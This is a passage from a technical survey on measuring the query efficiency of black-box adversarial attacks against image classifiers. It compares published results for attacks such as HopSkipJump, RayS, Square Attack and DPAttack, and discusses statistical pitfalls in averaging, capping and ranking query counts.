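| RayS (ℓ∞) | Flips a block of signs and makes one test | 36% | 64% |

The 7% for HopSkipJump is close to the share from the 30-round calculation. The split also matters when a system penalises queries that return the original label, because an attacker can rearrange a distance measurement so that fewer of its queries do so, but has little control over a point test. Newer attacks still draw on these methods. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts both the search along a path and the gradient estimate, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) follows the line of work from Opt and Sign-OPT to discrete searches.

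### Distance against queries

Score-based attacks such as Square Attack fix the perturbation budget first and stop when the label changes. An attack that starts from a misclassified image would meet that stopping condition immediately. Cheng, Le and colleagues therefore reported a 100% success rate for two such attacks, Boundary Attack and Opt, but this rate does not measure how much the final images differed from the originals.

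The attacker can stop at any time and will have an adversarial example at some distance from the original image. Researchers therefore plot this distance against the number of queries, usually taking the median over a set of images. Chen and colleagues give three points on this curve for untargeted ℓ2 attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each.

| Attack | Median distance after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
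|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

A distance of 2.78 equals changing every value by about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, and 0.56 equals changing every value by fewer than 3. HopSkipJump reaches 0.56 in about five rounds, the most it can run with 1,000 queries. The next 19,000 queries reduce the distance by only 0.43.

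The evaluator has to choose a distance that counts as success to turn such a curve into a query count. With a threshold of 0.6, HopSkipJump's median distance reaches the threshold in under 1,000 queries, and Boundary Attack's takes between 5,000 and 20,000. With a threshold of 0.2 on the same network, HopSkipJump needs more than 5,000 queries, and Boundary Attack has not succeeded after 20,000.

The threshold can also change which attack looks better. At a threshold of 1, Opt beats Boundary Attack, since it is already at 0.77 after 5,000 queries. At a threshold of 0.28, Boundary Attack succeeds within 20,000 queries and Opt doesn't. The final gap on CIFAR-10 is small, but the reversal is clearer on an ImageNet ResNet-50. There, Opt is at 13.91 and Boundary Attack at 31.95 after 5,000 queries, but after 20,000 Opt is at 5.26 and Boundary Attack at 2.71.

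Some published query counts depend on an easily overlooked stopping rule. For Opt on ResNet-50, Cheng and colleagues list averages of 71,100, 127,086 and 237,342 queries at three stopping points of the same attack, with average distances of 6.98, 4.71 and 3.11. A reader who saw only the first count would think the network much easier to fool than a reader who saw only the last.

The starting image also affects the curve. For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues mix noise into the original until the label changes, which gives a starting point closer to the original than pure noise would. Their targeted attacks have to start from an image of the target class. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance after 20,000 queries was 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that some targeted runs get stuck because of where they started.

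The distance an attack reaches is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Chen and Gu ran three decision-based attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with up to 40,000 queries per image. The average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.202 with Sign-OPT, 0.060 with HopSkipJump and 0.038 with RayS. Sign-OPT was designed for ℓ2, which probably explains much of its poor result, but an evaluator who ran only Sign-OPT would have put the boundary more than five times as far away as RayS did.

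### Adding a threshold

Chen and Gu also measured conventional query counts by stopping each attack once the ℓ∞ distance fell below a fixed ε. On ResNet-50, they set ε to 0.05 and allowed at most 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | 14.2% | 1,344.5 | 655.5 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 3,103.5 | 2,434 |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 749.6 | 183 |
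| RayS | 99.8% | 574 | 296 |

HopSkipJump has the lowest median query count, but it succeeded on a fifth of the images, and its median covers only those. RayS succeeded on almost all the images, including the hard ones that raise its median.

HopSkipJump's 19.9% success rate in this table is hard to reconcile with its published curve. Chen and colleagues report a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of their images were well within the 0.05 limit after half the budget. Debenedetti and colleagues later measured a median distance of 8/255 (about 0.031) after 3,591 queries, which is closer to that curve. The low success rate is therefore probably due more to how Chen and Gu ran HopSkipJump than to the network or the method.

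RayS still has a large lead, since it reached the same distance in 328 queries, but it does not lead at every threshold. It accepts only changes that bring an immediate improvement, so it fails to find very small perturbations. Debenedetti and colleagues note that HopSkipJump overtakes it when the query budget is large enough.

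## Why one model gets different query counts from different attacks

The query counts of RayS and HopSkipJump can differ tenfold on the same network, so the network can't be the cause. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five decision-based attacks on the same ImageNet ResNet-50 and counted the queries each needed to reduce the median distance between its adversarial images and the originals to a fixed target.

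| Target | Attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 |
| | Sign-OPT | 2,873 |
| | Boundary Attack | 4,555 |
| | Opt | 9,731 |
| ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | RayS | 328 |
| | HopSkipJump | 3,591 |

Opt needs 5.6 times as many queries as HopSkipJump to reach the ℓ2 target, and HopSkipJump needs 11 times as many as RayS to reach the ℓ∞ target. Opt needs 9,731 queries and Sign-OPT needs 2,873. Most of this difference is probably because Sign-OPT replaces most of Opt's distance measurements with single tests.

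The choice of attack can change which kind of perturbation the network seems to resist better. HopSkipJump needs about twice as many queries to reach the ℓ∞ target as the ℓ2 target, but with the best attack for each, the ℓ∞ target takes less than a fifth as many queries as the ℓ2 target.

### Changing one part of Square Attack at a time

Two attacks usually differ in many ways. To separate some of these differences, Andriushchenko and colleagues changed individual parts of Square Attack and reran it against ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and a limit of 10,000 queries. Every version had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the average query counts all cover the same images.

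| Pixels changed at each step | Random signs | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per value | Random noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for the whole square | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
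| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The first and last rows use the same random search from the same starting pattern, but the mean query count falls from 401 to 73. The full drop requires both grouping the pixels into a square and using one sign per channel. Using one sign per channel reduces the mean by only 15% when the pixels are scattered, but by more than half when they form a square.

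Suppose the gradient is the same at all 2,500 pixels of a 50-by-50 square, and changing one colour channel of a single pixel has an effect of one unit. If the attack changes that channel in the same direction at every pixel, the effects add up to 2,500 units. If it chooses the direction at random for each pixel, most of the effects cancel, typically leaving only about 50 units. Using the same direction helps less when the pixels are scattered, because their gradients often have different signs.

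The starting pattern mostly affects the easy images. With squares, replacing random noise with vertical stripes cuts the median query count from 26 to 11 and the mean from 91 to 73. With scattered pixels, the same replacement cuts the median from 132 to 48 but slightly raises the mean, from 393 to 401. The stripes fool the network on many images almost immediately, which lowers the median, while the mean depends more on the hard images that need a long search. In the ℓ2 version of the attack, the starting pattern matters much less, and four different patterns give medians between 170 and 189.

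Andriushchenko and colleagues also varied the attack's only free parameter, the starting share $p$, from 0.0125 to 0.4. The mean stayed below 140 queries and the median below 20. They still used different values for different tasks, such as 0.8 for two adversarially trained classifiers of handwritten digits and 0.01 for targeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet. Published counts exclude the queries an attacker would use to find a good value by trial and error, and they note that even a rough search would take too many queries to be practical.

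The random seed affects the mean query count more on robust models. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the mean barely changed from seed to seed. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, ten runs gave a mean of 299 queries with a standard deviation of 47, or 16%. Robust accuracy over the same runs was 87.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Few attacks on this classifier succeed, so the query count is averaged over a small number of images, and a lucky start can change it noticeably.

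### Starting closer to the boundary

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu and colleagues argue that designers of decision-based attacks have focused on the search and neglected its starting point. Most of these attacks begin with random noise, an unrelated photograph or, as in RayS, the same change to every pixel value. Liu and colleagues' DPAttack instead builds its starting direction from the photograph it is attacking.

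1. It converts the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels and cuts each into small blocks, for example 8 by 8 pixels. It then describes each block as a weighted sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, as JPEG compression does.
2. For each wave pattern, it calculates how much the weight varies from block to block.
3. It adds random noise to the weights, with more noise for the patterns that vary more. In most photographs these are the coarse ones.
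4. It converts the result back into pixels and records only whether each value went up or down. This list of plus and minus signs is the starting direction.

These steps use no queries. On ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.518 for the RayS start. The median was 0.069, so for half of the images the attack starts at most 0.019 outside a perturbation budget of 0.05.

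Liu and colleagues explain this success by arguing that networks are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary photographs, but this explanation is less well supported than the result itself. In the brightness channel, to which all the networks they tested are most sensitive, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 but only 0.03 for ResNet-50.

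They also prove that the starting direction agrees on average with the sign of the gradient, but the proof assumes that the random noise is correlated with the gradient. The method draws its noise without using the gradient, and any noise pattern is as likely as its exact opposite, so the average agreement should be zero. A simpler explanation is that coarse patterns affect these networks strongly whichever way they point. Plain random colour squares, which use no frequency statistics, already reduce the average distance to 0.091.

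After choosing where to start, DPAttack flips groups of signs and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer, much as RayS does. RayS divides the picture by position, which can split a run of equal signs, but DPAttack keeps each run together. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values but only 6,000 to 20,000 such runs, depending on the block size, so DPAttack has less to search.

Liu and colleagues compared DPAttack with RayS and with ADBA, a successor to RayS that avoids most exact distance measurements. Each test used ResNet-50, 200 images and ε = 0.05. One version of DPAttack has a fixed block size, and the other uses about 15 queries per image to choose the block size.

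| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed block size | DPAttack, block size chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 10 queries, the fixed version of DPAttack fooled the network on 37.0% of images, while RayS fooled it on 2.0%. With a budget of 5,000 queries, all four attacks succeeded on every image, so their medians are directly comparable. The median was 263 queries for RayS, 102 for ADBA, and 49 and 39 for the two versions of DPAttack. Switching from RayS to DPAttack would therefore cut this network's median query count by a factor of 5.4 or 6.7, depending on the version.

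The advantage is much smaller on an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. With 1,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 44.5% of images, ADBA on 45.0%, and DPAttack on 50.5% with a fixed block size and 48.5% with a chosen one. DPAttack's median query counts over successful attacks were 73 and 90, both higher than ADBA's 58. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all four attacks succeeded on between 20.0% and 22.5% of images, a difference of five images out of 200.

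A good start also needs a search that suits it. Liu and colleagues combined the frequency-based start with ADBA's older search and allowed 500 queries. On ViT-B/32, this combination had a 75.5% success rate, the same as a start that changes every value in the same direction. On the robust WideResNet-50 it did much worse than that simpler start, at 28.5% against 45.0%. With DPAttack's new search, the frequency-based start reached 85.5% on ViT-B/32 and 47.0% on WideResNet-50. The start matters most at very small budgets. On ViT-B/32, replacing the new search with the old one lowered DPAttack's success rate by half a percentage point at 50 queries and by 11 points at 300.

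### The same attack run by different groups

Two groups can also get different counts from nominally the same attack. Debenedetti and colleagues needed 4,555 queries to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 on ResNet-50 with Boundary Attack. When Chen and colleagues ran the attack on the same architecture, the distance was still 31.95 after 5,000 queries. Differences in the starting image, step sizes or code could each produce such a gap.

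RayS is easier to reproduce. Chen and Gu reported a mean of 574 queries and a median of 296 on ResNet-50, and Liu and colleagues got 522 and 263.

Published results for HopSkipJump conflict. Liu and colleagues report that it succeeded on 20.0% of images with 300 queries and 21.0% with 5,000, close to the 19.9% that Chen and Gu found with 10,000. Debenedetti and colleagues, however, needed 3,591 queries to bring half of their images within a stricter distance limit. A working HopSkipJump keeps getting closer to the original image as it makes more queries, so the nearly flat success rate between 300 and 5,000 suggests a problem in the set-up.

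The number of random directions HopSkipJump tests in each round could affect its query count. The default is 100 in the first round, so an attack limited to fewer than 100 queries can't finish that round. Liu and colleagues found that such attacks never succeeded, so they tuned this number for their comparison.

More directions per round give a better estimate of where to move, but with diminishing returns. Under the approximation that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived, the estimate's expected cosine similarity with the true gradient for an image of 150,528 values is 0.021 with 100 directions and 0.046 with 500. Five times as many queries per round therefore only slightly more than double the similarity, and the attack can run fewer rounds with the same total number of queries.

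An attacker can also waste queries without noticing. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a version of HopSkipJump that sends every query three times and takes the majority answer, in case the classifier gives different answers to the same input. On a digit classifier whose answers were always consistent, this tripled the query count but barely changed the final distance, which was 0.005 instead of 0.006.

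### Whether the order of models survives

Query counts that depend on the attack could still be useful if every attack put models in the same order. ImageNet tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues give some support for this. Inception v3 took the most queries on average, ResNet-50 fewer and VGG-16 the fewest, for all five ℓ∞ attacks with results on all three networks and for the three ℓ2 attacks. The order for Square Attack was the same at ε = 4/255 as at ε = 0.05.

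The size of the gap between models depended on the attack. The ℓ∞ Square Attack needed 6.4 times as many queries on Inception v3 as on VGG-16. The ratio was 2.0 for one of the evolutionary attacks and 1.4 for SimBA, an ℓ2 attack. A claim that one model is six times harder to attack than another therefore applies only to the attack used to measure it.

These averages also leave out the images on which an attack failed. In the ℓ2 tests, Bandits failed on 10.2% of images with VGG-16 and 6.8% with ResNet-50, while SimBA failed on 7.9% with VGG-16 and 12.7% with ResNet-50. Judged by failure rate, which of these networks is harder to fool depends on the attack.

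The attacks' results differ more when convolutional networks are compared with transformers. Liu and colleagues ran a range of decision-based attacks on two convolutional networks and ViT-B/32, with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and up to 5,000 queries. Six of the attacks had the following success rates.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, fixed block size | 67.5% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
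| Tangent | 61.5% | 66.0% | 55.5% |
| SurFree | 52.0% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| CGBA | 34.0% | 37.0% | 52.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 10.0% | 9.5% | 29.5% |
| Bounce, random start | 9.0% | 8.5% | 54.0% |

The transformer looks the most robust of the three networks under the first three attacks and the least robust under the last three. The HopSkipJump row deserves little weight because of the doubts about that set-up, and Bounce's very low rates on the convolutional networks look similarly doubtful. CGBA's result is harder to dismiss, because the gap of 18.5 points between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 is too large to explain by chance in a sample of 200 images. SurFree's gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

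The order of the models can also reverse under an ℓ∞ budget. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 queries, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack all succeeded less often on ViT-B/32 than on ResNet-50. TtBA, which estimates the direction of the boundary as HopSkipJump does, succeeded more often on ViT-B/32 (41.0% of images) than on ResNet-50 (32.5%), and did so at every budget from 100 to 5,000 queries.

Even closely related attacks can rank networks differently, at least when the query budget is small. Liu and colleagues compared six further ImageNet networks. At 50 queries, EfficientNet-B0 was the easiest to fool with ADBA, Inception v3 with DPAttack using a fixed block size, and RegNet-X-8GF with DPAttack using a chosen block size. At 500 queries, the three attacks grouped the networks in roughly the same way. Each succeeded on at least 85% of images with those three networks and on at most 67.5% with the transformers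 SwinV2-T and DeiT-B.

Large differences in robustness are easier to detect. In the ℓ∞ tests by Liu and colleagues, which had a budget of 1,000 queries, all eight attack variants, including those that performed badly, succeeded less often on the adversarially trained WideResNet-50 than on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 or ViT-B/32. On this evidence, query-limited attacks can distinguish an adversarially trained network from ordinary ones, but a single attack can't reliably rank ordinary networks of different designs.

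### Taking the best attack for each image

An evaluator can reduce the dependence on any single attack by running several and keeping the lowest count for each image. If $N_1(x),\dots,N_k(x)$ are the counts of $k$ attacks on image $x$, the result is

$$N_{\min}(x) = \min\{N_1(x),\dots,N_k(x)\}.$$

Taking the lowest query count across several attacks for each image gives a tighter upper bound on the fewest queries any attack could need than using one attack alone. It also works for images on which some of the attacks fail, as long as one succeeds.

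$N_{\min}$ understates the number of queries a real attacker would need, because the attacker doesn't know which attack will work best on a given image. Suppose one attack needs 40 queries for the cat photograph and 4,000 for a photograph of a dog, and another needs 4,000 for the cat and 40 for the dog. The minimum is 40 for both images, but an attacker who alternates between the two attacks needs up to 80. With $k$ attacks in rotation, the attacker needs at most $k\,N_{\min}(x)$ queries, so a fair report would give both $N_{\min}$ and the number of attacks and settings used to compute it.

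For attacks that use randomness, the evaluator should average query counts over seeds before taking the minimum over attacks. If an evaluator runs Square Attack with a thousand seeds and keeps the lowest count for each image, many images will appear to need only one query because one of the random striped patterns happened to work. An attacker could not have known in advance which pattern to send.

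The evaluator's total query count also grows quickly. Six attacks limited to 10,000 queries each can use 60,000 queries per image, or 60 million for 1,000 images. For one robust digit classifier, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image with up to 20,000 queries per run, or up to a million per image. They counted the attack as successful on an image if any run fooled the classifier. This brought robust accuracy down to 88.25%, compared with 91.47% for SignHunter.

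DPAttack makes part of this selection inside the attack and counts the queries it uses to do so. It tries several block sizes at the same perturbation strength and drops those that fail while another succeeds. This takes about 15 queries per image on ordinary networks and 25 on robust ones. On ResNet-50, the selection saved queries overall, with a median of 39 compared with 49 for the fixed block size. On the robust WideResNet-50, it did not save queries overall, and the success rate within 1,000 queries was 2 points lower than with the fixed size. The comparison favors the fixed version because its count excludes the queries Liu and colleagues used to choose its block size, which they did by comparing success rates across query budgets.

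## How query counts are averaged, capped and compared

Researchers usually leave failed attacks out of the average query count, so an attack that fools a network on every image can have the same average as one that fools it on half of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a budget of 10,000 queries per image as standard, and report the failure rate with the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks. *BlackboxBench* also averages over successes only, and *ADBA* (2024) uses the same budget and reports the same three kinds of figures.

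### Hard images drop out of the average

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the ℓ2 version of Square Attack with Bandits and with SimBA, the attack from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). SimBA adds or subtracts one small pattern at a time and keeps the changes that lower the score of the correct class. The results for SimBA and Square Attack on Inception v3, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, were as follows.

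| | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Mean queries over the attack's own successes | 651 | 1,100 |
| Median queries over the attack's own successes | 564 | 385 |
| Mean queries on images that all three attacks fooled | 647 | 352 |
| Median queries on images that all three attacks fooled | 552 | 181 |

When each attack's mean covers only the images it fooled, SimBA needs about 40% fewer queries on average than Square Attack. On the images that all three attacks fooled, SimBA needs almost twice as many. The first comparison favors SimBA because Square Attack's mean of 1,100 queries includes hard images on which SimBA failed, while SimBA's mean excludes them.

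The figures also give a rough estimate of how hard those images were. SimBA succeeded on 64.5% of the images, so the shared set can't be larger than that. If it is about that size, Square Attack's remaining successes averaged around 2,800 queries.

SimBA is unlikely to have had many successes at high query counts. The patterns it adds are orthogonal and it never undoes a change, so the perturbation only grows. Once the perturbation reaches the ℓ2 limit of 5, any later success would exceed it. SimBA's low mean query count therefore partly reflects how early it gets stuck.

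The order of the means also changes on ResNet-50. SimBA has a lower mean query count than Square Attack when each is averaged over its own successes (582 versus 616), but a higher one over the successes they share (563 versus 287). On VGG-16, Square Attack has the lower mean in both cases.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) pointed out that a better attack can have a worse average query count because it also succeeds on difficult images shortly before the query budget runs out. Its tables therefore include each attack's average over the images on which NES, the weakest attack in the comparison, succeeded. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the paper's new attack needed 33% fewer queries than Bandits when each was averaged over its own successes, and 53% fewer when both were averaged over the images NES succeeded on.

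Averaging only over images that every attack fooled makes the comparison between attacks fairer, but it leaves only the easy images. NES fooled just 29.5% of the images, and the mean for Bandits fell from 1,877 queries to 520 when the average covered only those. Adding an even weaker attack to the comparison would shrink the set again. The average therefore does not estimate how many queries a typical image takes.

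### Two attacks on ten images

Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks on the same ten images with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A fools the network on six images after 100 queries each and fails on the other four. Attack B fools the network on all ten, after 200 queries on each of those six and 2,000 on each of the other four.

| Statistic | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 100 | 920 |
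| Mean with each failure entered as 10,000 | 4,060 | 920 |
| All queries divided by the number of successes | 6,767 | 920 |
| The same, if the attacker gives up after 100 queries with A or 200 with B | 167 | 333 |

All of these figures are correct, but they apply to different attackers. The mean of 100 applies to an attacker who knows in advance which four images will fail and skips them. The mean of 4,060 applies to one who tries every image and uses the full query budget on each failure. That attacker makes 40,600 queries in total and gets six adversarial examples, or about 6,767 queries per example.

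The figure of 167 applies to an attacker who has plenty of interchangeable images and has learned that A works within 100 queries or not at all. Trying A on all ten images then takes 1,000 queries and yields six adversarial examples. Doing the same with B and a limit of 200 takes 2,000 queries for the same six.

Someone who needs one particular image to work, such as a photograph for a forged passport, can't move on to an easier one. With A this attacker has a 60% chance of success, while B always succeeds within 2,000 queries. Trying A for 100 queries and switching to B if it fails would be slightly better still, averaging 900 queries per image.

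Counting each failure as the full query budget also makes the result depend on the budget. If the evaluator had allowed only 2,000 queries, attack A's mean would be 860 instead of 4,060, and A would look better than B.

Published query budgets differ. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) caps attacks at 2,000 queries on the grounds that 10,000 is unrealistically many, and it reports the average query count both over successful attacks and over all images. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) recalculates its results with each failure counted as 10,000 queries, and notes that this makes the median 10,000 whenever an attack succeeds on fewer than half of the images.

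A larger budget can also raise the success-only mean. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) increased the budget of AutoZOOM, a more efficient successor to ZOO, from 2,000 queries to 4,000. The attack found 17.2% more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% more on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The extra examples all took more than 2,000 queries, so they raised the mean even though the attack succeeded more often.

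### Robust networks can look easy to fool

Suya and colleagues divide all the queries an attack makes, including those on failed images, by the number of adversarial examples it finds. They also report the success rate and the average number of queries per image. From these figures and their budget of 4,000 queries, we can estimate the mean for successful attacks alone. The calculation for AutoZOOM follows.

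| Network and goal | Success rate | Mean over successes (calculated) | Queries per image | Queries per adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, targeted | 91.3% | about 1,230 | 1,471 | 1,610 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, untargeted | 7.5% | about 730 | 3,755 | 50,102 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, targeted | 92.9% | about 900 | 1,117 | 1,203 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, untargeted | 64.3% | about 410 | 1,692 | 2,632 |

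On both datasets, the success-only mean makes the robust network look easier to attack than the ordinary one. Suya and colleagues say the attacks on the robust networks were significantly harder, even though they were untargeted and untargeted attacks are normally easier than the targeted ones used on the ordinary networks. The last column supports this. On the robust MNIST network, failed attacks used more than 98% of all the queries.

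*BlackboxBench* found a similar pattern on ImageNet. Successful attacks on adversarially trained networks needed about as many queries as successful attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, but attacks on the adversarially trained networks succeeded much less often. For networks like these, the success rate gives most of the information about robustness. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (2021) warns that a low average query count does not mean an attack performs well if the network's accuracy remains high, because the average leaves out failed attacks.

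To compare network architectures, *BlackboxBench* divides the success-only mean by the success rate, so a higher ratio indicates a network that is harder to attack. This does penalise failures, but only lightly. If $m$ is the mean over successes and $s$ the success rate, then

$$\frac{m}{s} = m + \frac{1-s}{s}\,m.$$

There are $(1-s)/s$ failures for every success, so the ratio counts each failure as $m$ queries, as if the attacker had given up after an average-length attack. On the robust MNIST network this would give a little under 10,000 queries per adversarial example, about a fifth of what the attack used. The ratio may still put networks in a sensible order, but it doesn't estimate how many queries an attacker needs.

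### Failures as censored observations

When an attack stops at 10,000 queries without success, the evaluator knows only that this attack needs more than 10,000 queries on this image. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Leaving it out discards that information, and entering it as 10,000 understates the number of queries needed.

Researchers who measure the running times of computer programs have the same problem. *Too much information* (2022) studies programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, some of which take too long to finish. It uses survival analysis, which estimates the probability $S(q)$ that the event of interest has not happened by time $q$. For an attack, $q$ is a number of queries and the event is the first wrong label within the perturbation budget. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* of this probability is

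$$\hat{S}(q) = \prod_{q_i \le q}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where the $q_i$ are the query counts at which attacks succeeded, $d_i$ is the number of attacks that succeeded at $q_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still running just before.

If every image has the same budget and nothing else interrupts an attack, the survival curve shows the share of images on which the attack has not yet succeeded at each query count. This share is one minus the success rate at that count, so the survival curve gives the same information as the success-at-budget curve.

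The estimator is useful when attacks stop at different points, for example because a service blocks an account or because the evaluator combines tests with different budgets. Suppose three of ten attacks succeed at 500 queries, a service blocks two others at 1,000, one more succeeds at 2,000, and the last four reach 10,000 without succeeding. After 500 queries the estimate of $S$ is 0.7. Five attacks are still running just before the success at 2,000, and four remain after it, so the estimate falls to 0.7 × 4/5 = 0.56, a success rate of 44%. Counting the blocked attacks as failures would give 40%, and dropping them would give 50%.

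The estimate assumes that the blocked attacks would have succeeded as often as the ones that continued. If the service tends to block attacks that are making little progress, 44% is too high.

Survival analysis can't show how attacks would have performed beyond the largest query budget. Some of Square Attack's failures might become successes with more queries, while SimBA's mostly would not. Some images may have no adversarial example within ε, which would make both the number of queries they require and the uncapped mean infinite. Medians and other percentiles are less affected by these failures. If an attack succeeds on 60% of images, the evaluator can give the exact median and report the 90th percentile as "more than 10,000".

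### Success-at-budget curves

A success-at-budget curve plots the share of images on which the attack has succeeded against the number of queries used. Failures keep the curve below 100%, so researchers don't have to decide how to include them in an average.

Dong and colleagues made curves of this kind central to their benchmark, ARES. They tested eight models on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, allowed score-based attacks up to 20,000 queries, and plotted each model's accuracy against the number of queries. For ℓ∞ attacks, they fixed ε at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. They also plotted accuracy against ε, with the number of queries fixed. Accuracy counts all test images, including those the model mislabels without any attack, so the curves start at the model's ordinary accuracy. The success rate counts only images the model originally labelled correctly.

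Dong and colleagues recommend curves as the main way to report robustness because the ranking of two defences can change along them. Under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, for example, TRADES had higher accuracy than PGD-AT, another kind of adversarial training, at ε = 0.05 but lower accuracy at ε = 0.15. A table for either value alone would not have shown this reversal.

Curves can also show differences between attacks that the final success rates do not. In the ℓ∞ tests on Inception v3, Square Attack and SignHunter both ended with success rates of at least 99%, but between 100 and 1,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of every other attack.

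Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, attribute some of the contradictions in the literature to crossing curves. Two studies can both measure correctly and still disagree about which attack is better if one compares them at a point before the curves cross and the other at a point after. Wu and colleagues propose comparing the area under each curve. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* does this too, on the grounds that a few images that need many queries can dominate an average.

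For a curve plotted against queries, the area doesn't solve that problem. If $F(q)$ is the success rate after $q$ queries, $N$ the number of queries an image needs and $b$ the budget, then

$$\int_0^b F(q)\,dq = b - \mathbb{E}[\min(N,b)].$$

The last term is the mean with each failure counted as the full budget, so the area is the same statistic in another form. In the ten-image example, A has an area of 10,000 − 4,060 = 5,940 and B has an area of 9,080. With a budget of 2,000, the areas are 1,140 for A and 1,080 for B, so A again ranks above B.

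The curve itself is more useful, because it lets a reader work out the cost for an attacker who gives up on each image after $b$ queries:

$$C(b) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(N,b)]}{F(b)}.$$

The number of queries per adversarial example is the average number of queries per image divided by the share of images on which the attack succeeds. For attack A, it is 167 at $b$ = 100 and 6,767 at $b$ = 10,000. An attacker who stops too late can therefore use about 40 times as many queries per adversarial example as one who stops at the right time.

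Ilyas and colleagues compared Bandits and NES by plotting the mean number of queries per success at each success rate, so that both attacks were averaged over equal shares of the images. Bandits needed fewer queries at every rate. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2020) includes the same kind of plot and histograms of the individual query counts.

One test with a large query budget doesn't always give an accurate curve for smaller budgets, because some attacks, such as Square Attack, adapt their search to the total budget. Evaluators interested in small budgets have to test them separately. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024), for instance, uses five budgets between 100 and 1,000 queries.

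For decision-based attacks, *BlackboxBench* plots the size of the change to the image against the number of queries, which avoids choosing a distance threshold. *RoBIC* instead reports the half-distortion, which is roughly the size of change that fools the model on half of the images.

### Attackers who can choose their images

Query counts vary widely between images, even for one attack on one network. In *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*, Suya, Evans and Tian attacked 500 CIFAR-10 pictures of cats, trying to make a network label each one as a ship. The AutoZOOM attack averaged 4,263 queries per image, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries, the maximum allowed. It failed on about 180 images, and those failures account for roughly 84% of the average, so the successful attacks must have averaged only about 1,000 queries.

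An attacker who needs 50 adversarial examples and has 500 pictures to choose from can try to avoid the hard ones by starting with those the network already scores highest for the target class, "ship". With AutoZOOM, this took 3.7% as many queries as attacking the pictures in random order, and 1.5 times as many as the best possible choice made with hindsight.

Suya and colleagues found similar variation in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. In a targeted NES attack on ImageNet, the easiest tenth of the images that needed a search took 1,522 queries each, compared with an average of 14,828 for the whole set. They also used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to test whether an attacker could identify the easy images in advance. The attacker used surrogate models to prepare a candidate for each of 1,000 images, then sent each candidate to the target once. About a tenth of the candidates worked immediately.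 The attacker ranked the remaining images by how close the target's scores were to a wrong label.

Finding ten more adversarial examples took 1,248 queries with this ranking and 26,336 in random order. The random-order figure, about 2,600 queries per example, is close to what would be expected from the average for this network. The average is therefore a reasonable estimate of the queries an attacker needs when working in random order, but it is many times too high for an attacker who can choose which inputs to attack.

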